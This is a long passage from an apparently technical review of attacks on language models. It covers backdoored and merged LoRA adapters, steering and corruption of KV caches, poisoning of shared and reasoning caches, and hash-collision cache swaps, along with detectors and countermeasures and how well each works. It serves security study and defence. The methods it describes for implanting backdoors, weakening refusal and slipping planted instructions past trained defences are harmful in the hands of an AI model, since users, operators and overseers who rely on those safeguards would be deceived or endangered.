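Attackers can also merge adapters themselves. In LoRATK, a later version of Liu and colleagues' work, the attacker trains one backdoored adapter and merges it with useful adapters that other people have published. Merging requires no further training, so the attacker can add the same backdoor to many adapters. An adapter's good performance is therefore poor evidence that it is safe, because the performance may come from an adapter that someone else made.

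Li and colleagues reproduced this attack on the instruction-tuned versions of two models. Qwen3 4B refused 98–99% of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% afterwards, while its accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions fell by about one point. On Llama 3.2 3B the attack success rate was 95–96%, but that model refused at most 2% of the requests before the merge, so the result can't be attributed to the merge.

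Li and colleagues don't report how often the merged Qwen3 model refused harmful requests without a trigger, so the merge may have weakened refusal in general. A general weakening would be much easier to discover than a true backdoor, since a user would only have to try a few harmful requests.

### Detecting a backdoor from the weights alone

A detector that reads the weights doesn't have to guess the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, a paper from February, look for signs that an adapter's change to the model is unusually concentrated. They start from the singular values of the matrix $BA$, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of its main directions. One of their statistics is the share of the largest singular value:

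$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give $E = 0.8$, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The researchers expected backdoors to score higher, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response might need only a few directions. They computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices and trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

They did this separately for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model. The detectors made no mistakes on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model.

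This test was easy for the detectors in some ways. The attackers used a rare token or a short phrase as the trigger, and the detectors had trained on examples of both. The attackers also didn't know about the detectors. In the main experiments, the adapters changed the attention matrices of one layer, whereas Lelle's adapters for Qwen2.5 changed 196 matrices across 28 layers. A detector for a new model family would need its own collection of clean and poisoned adapters.

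Lelle's results suggest that the perfect score may not carry over to other adapters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, several measures of concentration scored 0.52–0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure of how much the size of the change varied between matrices scored 1.0 on that model but 0.65 on Qwen2.5 7B, where the random starting weights affected it more than the poisoning did. The best of the 19 measures Lelle tried on the 7B model caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and changed different parts of the model. But they show that a detector has to be tested on adapters like the ones it will screen.

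A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a true false-alarm rate of several per cent. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 clean adapters on a sharing site. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier weight-based detector that was nearly perfect on its own benchmark but caught none of the adapters from a later attack.

### Suppressing a backdoor with LoRA-Patch

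Discarding a suspect adapter is the safest response, but a user may want to keep the useful part, which seems sometimes possible. When Liu and colleagues deleted the changes their mathematics adapter made to the MLP layers, the share of answers containing "Amazon" fell from 92.5% to 35%, with no drop in the mathematics score.

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, published in November, leave the adapter's weights alone and steer the model while it runs. They measure the refusal direction in the trusted base model and again with the adapter installed. On Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction further than a clean adapter did. LoRA-Patch then adds two vectors to the residual stream in each of the last eight layers:

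$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha_b b + \alpha_o \hat{o}$$

Here $b$ is the base model's refusal direction, and $\hat{o}$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to $b$. The numbers $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_o$ set the strengths. The user needs a trusted copy of the base model and access to its activations, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

The researchers tested five kinds of trigger, all of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows the average attack success rate on requests containing the trigger, for adapters trained on school mathematics and on common-sense questions.

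| Model | Mathematics: no defence | Mathematics: LoRA-Patch | Common sense: no defence | Common sense: LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 39% | 74% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 50% | 79% | 71% |

LoRA-Patch took about 15 seconds to prepare on Llama 3 8B and lowered the mathematics adapters' accuracy by about 1–2 points on average. But many attacks still succeeded, and Mistral 7B with a common-sense adapter was hardly safer than without the defence. Three other defences, based on further training or pruning, barely reduced the attacks' success rate in the mathematics tests.

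LoRA-Patch's average relative reduction in attack success on Llama 3 8B fell from 56% to 22% when the attacker knew about the defense and trained adapters to withstand it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't test their detector against an informed attacker, so its 100% accuracy isn't evidence that weight inspection would work better against one. That accuracy also measures how well the detector classifies adapters, while the LoRA-Patch figures measure how well it stops an attack in progress.

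LoRA-Patch always adds the base model's refusal direction, so some of its benefit may come from making the model refuse more in general. Tests of mathematics and common sense wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. There is also no obvious reason for LoRA-Patch to stop a backdoor that makes the model name a brand or change a label, since neither depends on refusal.

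### When a triggered backdoor counts as an implanted task

A triggered backdoor counts as latent task injection even though the trigger is usually text, because training has put the task into the adapter and the text only determines when the model carries it out. For example, citing an RFC can make a backdoored classifier pass an injection, and a question about OpenAI can make a backdoored model answer with another company's name, although neither text contains an instruction to do so. A prompt-level safeguard could still block the backdoor if someone knew the trigger.

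That safeguard's usefulness would depend on who supplies the trigger. To exploit Lelle's backdoor deliberately, an attacker needs both a victim who has installed the adapter and a way to send text to the classifier. A filter could check that text for the trigger. With Liu and colleagues' backdoor, the victim's own question about OpenAI is the trigger, and no operator could reasonably block every such question.

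Some hidden behaviours are also closer to a task than others. The backdoors that Huo and colleagues tried to suppress only make the model less likely to refuse. Mislabelling an injection is an outcome the attacker chose in advance, but a very simple one. Inserting a brand name is closer to what a hidden instruction in a document can achieve.

A backdoored agent would be a stronger case. Li and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack in which a trigger phrase makes an agent issue a command to download malware. The original study had reported success with adapters on models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, but Li and colleagues couldn't implant the backdoor with adapters in models of 1 to 4 billion. Retraining all the weights worked, but with the larger amount of poisoned data, four of the five models also produced the malicious command on 70–100% of clean requests, which would soon expose the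 attack. Li and colleagues checked for the command in a single response, so their test doesn't show whether an adapter could make an agent follow a plan over many steps and then return to its normal work.

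## What happens when cached states are altered directly?

Unlike an adapter, which is a file that its owner can test or delete, an altered KV cache may exist for only a few seconds. Once the system discards it, the prompt and the weights contain no trace of the attack. However, an attacker needs access to the serving system's memory to alter the cache directly. Zhang and colleagues stress this requirement of History Swapping and CacheTrap, two of the best-known attacks, because their own attack on shared caches needs only ordinary queries.

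An attacker with that access can easily ruin a model's answers. Controlling what the model does instead is much harder, and attacks have so far succeeded at narrow goals, such as changing the topic or producing a particular multiple-choice answer.

### Corrupted keys

*Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change cached keys but not the prompt or the weights. The attack is called Malicious Token Injection, although it injects no tokens. It adds random noise to the keys, rotates them or sets them to zero.

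A key affects the output only through its attention score. If the attacker changes the key at position $j$ from $k_j$ to $k_j + \delta_j$, the score becomes

$$\tilde{s}_j = \frac{q^{\top}(k_j + \delta_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = s_j + \frac{q^{\top}\delta_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Changing a cached key by a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ moves its attention score with a query $q$ by at most $\lVert q \rVert\,\varepsilon / \sqrt{d_k}$. The layer still averages the original values, so random noise in the keys makes the model attend to the wrong parts of its text but adds no new content.

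Strong noise can still do severe damage. On SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find answers in a passage, it cut the score from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 91% to 69.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. This noise was 25 times stronger than the highest level in the study's general setup, so these results reflect gross corruption. Milder changes did less damage. When a system answered questions from retrieved documents, corrupting the documents' cached states lowered a score for how well the documents supported the answers from 0.32 to 0.29.

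Hossain and colleagues also report that, with or without mild noise, one kind of AI agent succeeded 33% of the time and another never did. Because these rates were so low even without noise, the result is poor evidence of robustness. Their tests of defences are also poor evidence, because they tried clearing the cache periodically, masking parts of it at random and smoothing out abrupt changes only against corruption that hadn't lowered accuracy.

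All of these results show degraded output. The framework includes a variant that searches for especially damaging changes, but none of the reported experiments made a model pursue a goal the attacker had chosen.

### Replacing part of a conversation

History Swapping, which Ganesh and colleagues published in November 2025, replaces both the keys and the values in the cache with those from a coherent text on another subject. The researchers tested it on four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. While each model was explaining espresso, they overwrote part of the cached conversation with states from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

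The topic changed in 64 of 324 configurations. Each model had between 14 and 18 changes out of 81, and the larger models were no safer. In all 64 cases, the researchers had overwritten the states in every layer of the model. According to the paper's introduction, overwriting the later layers can redirect a model, but in the results the topic never changed in runs that left some layers alone. The list of settings implies that about 108 configurations overwrote every layer. If so, the attack worked in roughly 59% of those, well above the overall rate of 20%, but an attacker would have to overwrite every layer to achieve this.

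Partial overwrites had subtler effects. In one run with the 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers overwrote the cached states of only the later layers after a numbered list had reached item 8, and the list went back to item 6.

Even a full overwrite gave the attacker little control over what the model wrote. In one series, the researchers varied only how much of the history they replaced. With the smallest replacement, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote about coffee for about 800 more tokens before turning to stars. With the middle one, it repeated "1000" until it ran out of space, and with the largest, it switched to stars at once. These were single runs, so the pattern may be partly chance, but an attacker would face the same unpredictability in a live conversation.

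The models also tended to return to the original task. Across the experiments, they usually ended with a table summarising espresso variables, sometimes after a long passage on supernovae. Ganesh and colleagues take this as a sign that a model settles parts of its plan early. They also point out that the swap left part of the history in place, so the model could still read the espresso request and the start of its own answer.

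Making a model switch to a topic chosen in advance is a weak form of making it perform a chosen task. The runs that collapsed into repetition are degraded output. The researchers measured the switch by comparing passages of the output with texts about coffee and stars. They tried only these two topics, in single-turn conversations, and tested no countermeasure. Recomputing the states from the text would undo the swap but lose the time that caching saves.

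### A single flipped bit

Memory faults, such as those caused by Rowhammer, can also alter a cache. Two studies of single-bit flips reached very different results, largely because one flipped a random bit and the other flipped a carefully chosen one.

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, considered an attacker who rents part of the GPU that a serving system runs on. The attacker flips one bit in the cached states of a system prompt, and every request that begins with that prompt reads the faulty copy. They simulated these faults in software with vLLM and Qwen3 8B. The table covers questions that the model answered correctly without a fault.

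| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

Most of the changes to programs and reasoning were harmless, because the model reached a correct answer in a different way. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so changing it usually makes it wrong. Strict marking somewhat inflated the 59%, and the researchers got 47% when they read the answers themselves. Some of the errors in multiple-choice reasoning would have happened anyway, since just processing the questions in different batches made 1.5% of the answers wrong.

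Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even when there was no fault. Users would take the degraded output for ordinary mistakes. The attacker can't choose which answers will be wrong or what they will contain.

Yamamoto and Matsuura also wrote 100 requests for medical advice, which the system prompt told the model to decline. Eleven of the 30 faults they tried led the model to refuse and then make a medical claim anyway. This happened on only two of the requests, so the faults didn't make the model generally less willing to refuse.

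In earlier experiments, a checksum on each stored block caught all 120 faults with almost no loss of speed. vLLM's maintainers declined a report of the problem, submitted in April 2026, because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) studied a more selective attacker, who can flip one chosen bit in a cached value. This attacker knows the victim model's architecture but not its weights or training data. They tested the attack on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions or sort questions into categories. The flip made the models give the attacker's chosen answer at least 97% of the time, whatever the question, but they behaved normally without it.

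This counts as a chosen task, but a very small one. A model that answers "B" to everything has followed no instruction, and the study didn't test open-ended writing or actions. For each answer, the researchers also report the best of several candidate flips, judged on the test questions, so an attacker who had to choose one beforehand might do slightly worse.

Al Nahian and colleagues report that they carried out the attack physically on an NVIDIA A6000 and got the chosen answer every time. *BlockJack*, a later study of memory faults, describes their hardware work more cautiously, as a separate reproduction of an earlier bit-flip test. The main hardware defence is error-correcting memory, but some cloud providers leave it off because it reduces available memory and speed, and researchers have found ways around it.

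### Reading another customer's states

A fault can change an answer without changing the cached vectors. A serving engine such as vLLM keeps a table showing where in memory it has stored each request's states. If an entry in that table changes, the engine fetches another request's states. The stored vectors are intact, so a checksum on their contents would not detect the error.

*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send ordinary requests to a service and cause a memory fault on the machine that runs it, but can't see other customers' prompts. Depending on whose entry the fault changes, the attack either reveals the victim's information to the attacker or puts the attacker's text into the victim's answer.

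Disclosure worked in all seven models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, the attacker asked about flu and received advice on stage 2 lung cancer, the condition another patient had just described. This is a breach of privacy, so it falls outside the three outcomes.

The other version changes what the victim is told. In one example, a patient reported crushing chest pain, numbness in the left arm and cold sweats. The model normally advised seeking medical attention immediately. After the fault, it used the attacker's description of mild chest pain instead of the patient's symptoms. It suggested that food and stress might be the cause and no longer treated the case as an emergency.

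Across 248 medical scenarios, 5–41% of answers recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the patient's question. The range is wide partly because the AI models grading the answers disagreed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate was 5% under one judge and 32% under another. The researchers had checked that the judges could spot an answer written for a different patient, but that check doesn't show how accurately they rated urgency.

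Varying the attacker's text gave better evidence that it was steering the answers. When the attacker described more serious symptoms, the share of answers with less urgent advice fell by 8–13 percentage points. When the attacker described a different complaint, that share hardly changed, but fewer of the answers seemed to fit the patient's question.

This attack falls between degraded output and a chosen task. The attacker chooses the direction of the error, which takes more control than degrading the output, but the victim's question still sets the task, and the attacker supplies false facts rather than an instruction. The attack also doesn't shift the model's disposition, because the model responds normally to the symptoms it has been given.

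Those figures come from faults simulated in software. In physical tests on a server that ran a small model on an ordinary processor, the researchers achieved disclosure in 3 of 10 attempts and altered answers in 8 of 10. However, they used privileged software to put the table in a vulnerable part of memory and paused the engine while inducing the faults, neither of which the attacker they describe could do.

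The countermeasure is for the engine to keep a second record of which states belong to which request and check it before reading them. vLLM's maintainers confirmed this vulnerability in September 2026, although they had declined Yamamoto and Matsuura's report. The maintainers and the developers of Sonar, an engine derived from vLLM, wrote patches that stopped all the faults tested, with some loss of speed.

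### Agents that exchange caches

AI agents save time when they pass one another cached states instead of writing and rereading messages. But someone who alters a cache in transit can influence the whole team without changing any text.

In the May 2026 study *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tested a team of four copies of Qwen3 4B acting as planner, critic, refiner and judge. Altering what the critic passed to the refiner cut accuracy on GSM8K from 0.870 to as low as 0.027.

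That figure is the strongest result from a search over layers and strengths, counting only settings that still produced valid answers, and it used a direction trained to favour wrong answers. A simpler method, which extracts the main difference between normal runs and runs under a text attack, better shows how much the settings matter. When both keys and values were altered, its most damaging setting cut accuracy to 0.434, but the average across valid settings was 0.740 and the median was 0.810. Half of the valid settings therefore lowered the team's accuracy by no more than about six percentage points.

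For the three handoffs between agents, accuracy was 0.43–0.50 with the extracted directions and 0.72–0.90 with random directions of the same strength applied at the same places. So the direction of the disturbance matters, not just its size. But this comparison used the simpler method, so it doesn't show how much of the fall to 0.027 an equally strong random disturbance would have caused.

Some of the wrong answers were plausible. In one problem about staying under a calorie limit, the team normally answered 48 grams. After the attack, it assumed that it could use only whole servings, which the problem didn't say, and answered 0 grams. The simpler directions kept 92% of their effect at the handoffs on new problems, so their effect wasn't limited to the original problems.

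Altering keys alone with the simpler method gave an average accuracy of 0.655, compared with 0.879 for values alone and 0.472 for both. *KVMARK* (2026), which proposes a watermark for detecting altered caches, warns that monitoring answer quality would hardly reveal changes to values. But in the experiment above, a change that left the answers correct had failed as an attack. Values can matter a great deal to an attacker with a different goal, as CacheTrap shows by flipping a single bit.

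All of these results are cases of degraded output. The study didn't test jailbreaks or tool misuse, so even a fall to 0.027 is little evidence of whether an altered cache could make agents carry out an attacker's plan.

To detect such changes, the researchers compared the size of the states at each layer with the sizes in normal runs. This check caught 85% of even the weakest changes made to both keys and values with the simpler method, and falsely flagged about 4% of normal runs. It was much worse at detecting changes to an agent's own activations.

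In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (June 2026) gave each agent different evidence. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short written statement and its full cache, and the attacker controlled one or more specialists. A filter could check the statement, but the coordinator also used the cache.

Crude attacks, which replaced a specialist's states with random ones or greatly enlarged them, brought scores close to zero. An attacker who also had the coordinator's weights could use changes of normal size to reduce the number of correct answers from 21 to 5 out of 65 on one test and from 47 to 16 out of 100 on another. Checking the written statements did not detect these changes. Rejecting states of unusual size stopped the crude attacks but not those designed with this check in mind.

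In some cases, a specialist promoting a particular wrong answer got the coordinator to adopt it, and Brito and Baquero traced part of this effect to the cache. These cases are closer to making the model perform a task the attacker chose, although the coordinator was still answering the question it had been asked. In the other results, the output was degraded.

Their most successful countermeasure checks whether the states have been altered without trying to interpret them. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the cache, the written statement and details such as the sender's identity, then attaches the code to the message. The coordinator rejects anything that doesn't match its code. The system accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. It can't protect against a malicious specialist, which can attach a valid code to a harmful cache.

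### Instructions carried between different models

Agents built on different models can't read one another's caches directly, so a separately trained component called a *mapper* has to translate them. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the jailbreaks and planted instructions that the May study had left out. In their main example, a coding assistant sends a cheaper model to read a web page and gets back a translated cache instead of a summary. The main model then answers without processing the page itself.

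The main model in the test of planted instructions was Meta-SecAlign 8B, which was trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. When it read the material itself, it followed only 0.4% of the planted instructions. When a 3-billion-parameter model read the material and passed on a translated cache, Meta-SecAlign followed about 30% with each of four standard mappers and 44.2% in the worst case. It had been trained to tell instructions from data in its own internal states, but the states it received came from a model without that training.

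Translation also weakened refusal. In pairs of models from the same family, it raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 24.6 percentage points, even when nobody had tampered with the cache. When the attacker controlled the model that read the request, harmful requests succeeded more often in all 24 combinations of models and mappers tested.

The weaker refusal is a change in the model's disposition, whereas following a planted instruction is a task the attacker chose. The attacker has far more flexibility than with CacheTrap's fixed answers, because the instruction can be written in plain language. But this attacker doesn't alter the cache. The instruction starts as text on a page that the cheaper model reads in the ordinary way, so an input filter there could still catch it. A filter that checks only the text given to the main model would miss the instruction, because it isn't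 in that text.

Baser and colleagues' countermeasure corrects the translated cache before the main model uses it. When an attacker controlled the first model, the correction brought the success rate of harmful requests to within 4.5 points of the rate without translation, but a more resource-intensive attack designed to get past it still succeeded. An operator can also have the main model read the original text, which makes its training against planted instructions effective again but loses the efficiency that made passing caches attractive.

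## Can an ordinary user contaminate a cache that others reuse?

Ordinary users can't overwrite a cache directly. But some systems cache the states from one user's request and reuse them for other users, even when the text before the shared passage is different. On such a system, someone who can only send requests may be able to change the answers that other people get.

### Why the same sentence has different cached states

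In "The bank was closed", the word "bank" means a business if the previous sentence is "Maria wanted to ask about her mortgage" and the side of a river if it is "The flood had damaged the footpath". As a model processes the word, its attention layers bring in information from the previous sentence, so the keys and values it stores for "bank" differ between the two texts.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents money and the second represents rivers, and "bank" starts as $(1, 1)$. An attention layer then adds half of the preceding sentence's vector, which is $(2, 0)$ if that sentence is about a mortgage and $(0, 2)$ if it is about a flood. "Bank" becomes $(2, 1)$ after the mortgage sentence and $(1, 2)$ after the flood sentence. The next layer computes its keys and values from these vectors, so the keys and values differ too.

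Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by placing various texts before a passage and comparing the passage's cached states with those computed for the passage alone. The keys differed by about 50% and the values by about 25%. In a separate test, adding about 20% noise to the cached states changed a model's output. The differences are therefore large enough to affect output, although the noise test doesn't show that anyone can control the effect.

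Prefix reuse avoids the problem. If a new prompt $X$ and an earlier prompt $\tilde{X}$ share their first $S$ tokens, the stored keys and values for those tokens are correct for both:

$$X_{1:S} = \tilde{X}_{1:S} \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde{K}_{1:S} = K_{1:S},\quad \tilde{V}_{1:S} = V_{1:S}$$

The vLLM caching page uses the example sentence "A gentle breeze stirred the leaves as children laughed in the distance". If another prompt has "laughed in the distance" after different text, the engine finds no match and computes the states again.

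Position-independent reuse requires only that the passage itself matches, so it could load the states from the children's sentence into the hyena story. It is faster than prefix reuse when, for example, a company's assistant places the same FAQ page after a different document each time, because prefix reuse would have to recompute the whole page.

This speedup loses some accuracy even without an attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 73% of questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge test, without reuse and 58% with position-independent reuse. CacheBlend, which recomputes a selected share of the reused states, brought accuracy back to 68% by recomputing a tenth of them. Developers had treated the mismatch as an accuracy problem, and usually recompute only 10–20% of the states to correct it.

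### HijackKV

HijackKV, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, exploits the mismatch. The attacker sends a request that places crafted text before a passage other people are likely to use. The system stores the passage's states, which the crafted text has influenced, and loads them when another user's prompt contains the same passage. The victim's prompt contains only the ordinary passage and an ordinary question.

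The attack works only if the system uses position-independent reuse and shares its cache between users. In the main experiments, the attacker also used an identical copy of the model to prepare the text, which is realistic for a service built on an open-weight model.

The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of four sets, two general and two medical. For each question, they chose a plausible wrong answer in advance. The contaminated states covered 30% of the victim's context, and the system recomputed either none of them or 10%.

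The reported average success rate of 94% matches how often the attack changed the answer at all. The attack produced the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time, which is better evidence that the attacker controlled the output. A comparison on HotpotQA also supports this. When the system recomputed nothing, crafted text produced the chosen answer every time, while random text of the same length never did. A plain instruction worked 17.5% of the time and a passage of misinformation 23.5%.

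This attack produced an outcome the attacker chose, which most attacks on cached states failed to do. But the models' answers were only one to three words long, and the attacker prepared each contaminated passage for one question. The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, but not the exact wording, since the attack still worked 94% of the time on paraphrased questions.

The effect also faded as a conversation went on. The chosen answer appeared 55% of the time on average after about 1,000 tokens of unrelated text, and it appeared 47% of the time after about 2,000. In a programming test, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time, but its goal was to degrade the output by making the model begin its code with nonsense.

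The attack was weaker but still worked when the contaminated states covered less of the victim's context. When they covered 10% of it, the chosen answer appeared in 53–81% of cases, depending on how the system recomputed states.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker without a copy of the victim's model can prepare the text on a different model. Zhang and colleagues prepared it on Llama 3.1 8B and tried it on six others. The table shows their results, averaged over four reuse methods, and each model's normal accuracy on the same 200 HotpotQA questions.

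| Victim's model | Normal accuracy | Answer changed | Chosen answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 92% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 90% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 88% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 65% | 39% |

The attack lost most of its control over the answers when transferred to the 70-billion-parameter model. It still changed three quarters of them, but produced the chosen answer only 37% of the time. That rate would still be serious for a service that many people use, and the result shows that a larger model doesn't remove the danger.

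The researchers argue that rates were low on small models because those models are less capable, and capable models tend to represent things in similar ways. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B had almost the same normal accuracy, but the chosen answer appeared four times as often in the Llama model. The attack may have worked better there because the model belongs to the same family as the one used for preparation, although this made little difference for Llama 3.2 1B.

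### What the 94% leaves out

The main experiments assume that the system stores the contaminated states and that the victim's prompt then loads them. In practice, an attacker needs both to happen, so the overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{loaded once stored}) \times P(\text{works once loaded})$$

If one attempt in five were stored and one in ten of those reached a victim, a 94% success rate would fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Zhang and colleagues say a full assessment would benefit from tests on realistic traffic.

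They also point out that the first two probabilities tend to move in opposite directions. The more popular a passage is, the more likely it is to appear in a victim's prompt, but the more likely it also is that an honest user has already caused the system to cache it. The attack is therefore most practical for moderately shared material, such as an organisation's documents or code files. It also depends on which entries the system discards when the cache is full. Systems that prepare each document's states separately, with no user's text in front, are less exposed.

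A provider that screened every request before caching it would have a chance to reject HijackKV's crafted text. The text reaches the service in the attacker's own request, and the printed example is a conspicuous jumble of word fragments and symbols. The paper states that existing text-level defences can't stop the attack, which is right for a filter that checks only the victim's prompt.

The researchers ran all the experiments offline on their own systems. Before publication, they contacted the founders of a startup that sells position-independent caching, shared their analysis and results, and scheduled further discussions about safer designs. They don't report a fix.

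### The cost of recomputing states

The most direct remedy is to recompute more of the reused states from the victim's actual text. Recomputing all of them would remove any influence from the attacker's request, but it would also remove the benefit of reuse. Zhang and colleagues tested intermediate amounts of recomputation, using two methods. One combined two existing rules for choosing which states to recompute, and the other chose the states that received the most attention from the user's question. Overhead is given relative to recomputing 20% of the states with the combined method.

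| Share recomputed | Combined rules: attack success | Cost | Most-attended states: attack success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13% | 4.02 |

Recomputing 80% of the states with the combined rules cut the attack's success rate to 11.5%, with about 3.5 times the overhead of recomputing 20%. Overhead rises almost linearly, so recomputing everything would probably take about 4.4 times as much as recomputing 20%. An operator who recomputed 80% would therefore keep only about a fifth of the savings from reusing the cache.

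When few states are recomputed, choosing the most-attended ones gives more protection relative to the overhead. At 20% recomputation, it reduced the attack's success by a further 23.5 percentage points with 15% more overhead. About half of the attacks still worked, and an attacker who expects some recomputation can recover part of the lost success.

Discarding states works less well than recomputing them. Two existing defences that delete part of the cache reduced the attack's success rate by only 19 percentage points, even when they removed half of the cache. Against cache compression methods, the attack still worked 97% of the time on average. Many of these methods keep the states that most influence the answer, which include the contaminated ones.

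The researchers also suggest, but don't test, refusing to reuse a passage when recomputation shows that its stored states are too far from the correct ones. Keys already differ by about half in ordinary reuse, so a strict limit could reject much harmless reuse, while a loose one might let contaminated states through. Keeping each customer's cache separate would stop an outsider's request from reaching other customers.

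### Contaminated reasoning caches

Some experimental systems store the cached states of a model's past answers so the model can reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (October 2026) studied one such system in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*. It keeps the states of each final answer and discards the reasoning before it. The attacker in this study uses only the chat interface, but must be able to save an answer to a store that other users share.

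Suppose the attacker leads the model to conclude, wrongly, that a list should be sorted from largest to smallest, and to write a program that does this. The system discards the reasoning but stores the program's states, which the model computed while the reasoning was in its context. When someone later asks for a list sorted from smallest to largest, the system retrieves those states and the model may make the same mistake.

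The researchers tested three models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on two sets of programming tasks. On the programming tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the code ran and contained the intended error. In each cell below, the first figure is for a victim who asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for, and the second is for victims who asked related questions.

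| Model | GPQA | MBPP (programming) | BigCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 73%, 24% | 57%, 44% | 61%, 28% |
| GLM-4 9B | 79%, 22% | 71%, 46% | 77%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46%, 20% | 40%, 37% | 67%, 22% |

The attack succeeded 79% of the time for an identical question and 16–46% of the time for related ones. The GPQA figures for related questions are weak evidence that the attack worked, because each question has four options and a model guessing at random would pick the attacker's answer a quarter of the time. The programming results are more convincing, because a model is unlikely to make one particular error that often by chance.

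Even those results may overstate the danger to a working system. The researchers filled the store themselves with contaminated answers, apparently without including any uncontaminated ones. For each question, the system retrieved the three most similar entries, and in a real store most of those would probably come from honest users. The tests also used only about 50 related questions per dataset and no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

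The wrong answer in the stored text could by itself explain some of the attack's success. To isolate the effect of the discarded reasoning, Zhu and colleagues computed the states of the same answer with and without that reasoning before it. The states computed with the reasoning misled the models more often in every test.

A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5 7B removed the wrong answer from the stored text. The researchers wrote pairs of discarded passages that differed in only one value, such as a number, and followed each with the same neutral text. They then transferred the difference in the neutral text's states to a new run. In 83 of 96 pairs, this moved the model towards the value in the corresponding discarded passage, and on average it roughly doubled the odds of that value over the other. This is good evidence that discarded text leaves specific information behind in cached states, but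 the test measured the model's preferences, not its final answers.

A standard prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the stored answers. The detector looks for hostile instructions, and the answers contained ordinary text with a mistake in it. A reviewer who checked whether each program did what the question asked could have found the error. The attack is therefore only partly latent, because the discarded reasoning strengthens an error that the stored text already contains. Zhu and colleagues propose checking all the text that contributed to a cache, including the prompt and the reasoning, before storing it. They didn't test this, and it would add to the work of moderation.

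They also tested HijackKV on their tasks with limited compute. It succeeded in 2–68% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 94% in the original study. Getting a whole program to contain a chosen error is harder than changing a three-word answer, and more compute might have helped, but the lower rates suggest that the original figure won't hold for every kind of task.

### When prefix matching itself fails

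Zhang and colleagues call prefix reuse secure, and their reasoning holds when the engine compares the whole prefix. vLLM compares short identifiers instead, so it could load the wrong states if two texts share an identifier (a collision). Yamamoto and Matsuura note that such a collision needs no hardware fault, unlike the bit flips they studied.

An early version of vLLM's matching made collisions too easy to arrange. According to GitHub's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), the engine relied on Python's general-purpose hash function. Python 3.12 made vLLM's starting value for the hash a constant that anyone could look up, so an attacker who knew a prompt in use could search in advance for a different text with the same identifier and submit it first.

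The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-25183. According to GitHub's advisory, accidental collisions would occur an estimated once per trillion requests in a cache of 50,000 messages with an average length of 300, but an attacker can find one much faster by searching deliberately.

In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) demonstrated collisions of this kind on vLLM 0.6.4 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper gives no catalogue numbers, but the flaw it describes matches the advisory. In one test, they replaced the cached states of part of a system prompt with states from an instruction about which software package to use. The collision worked every time, and the model's later output followed the replacement. In another test, a model checking code for suspicious packages missed one.

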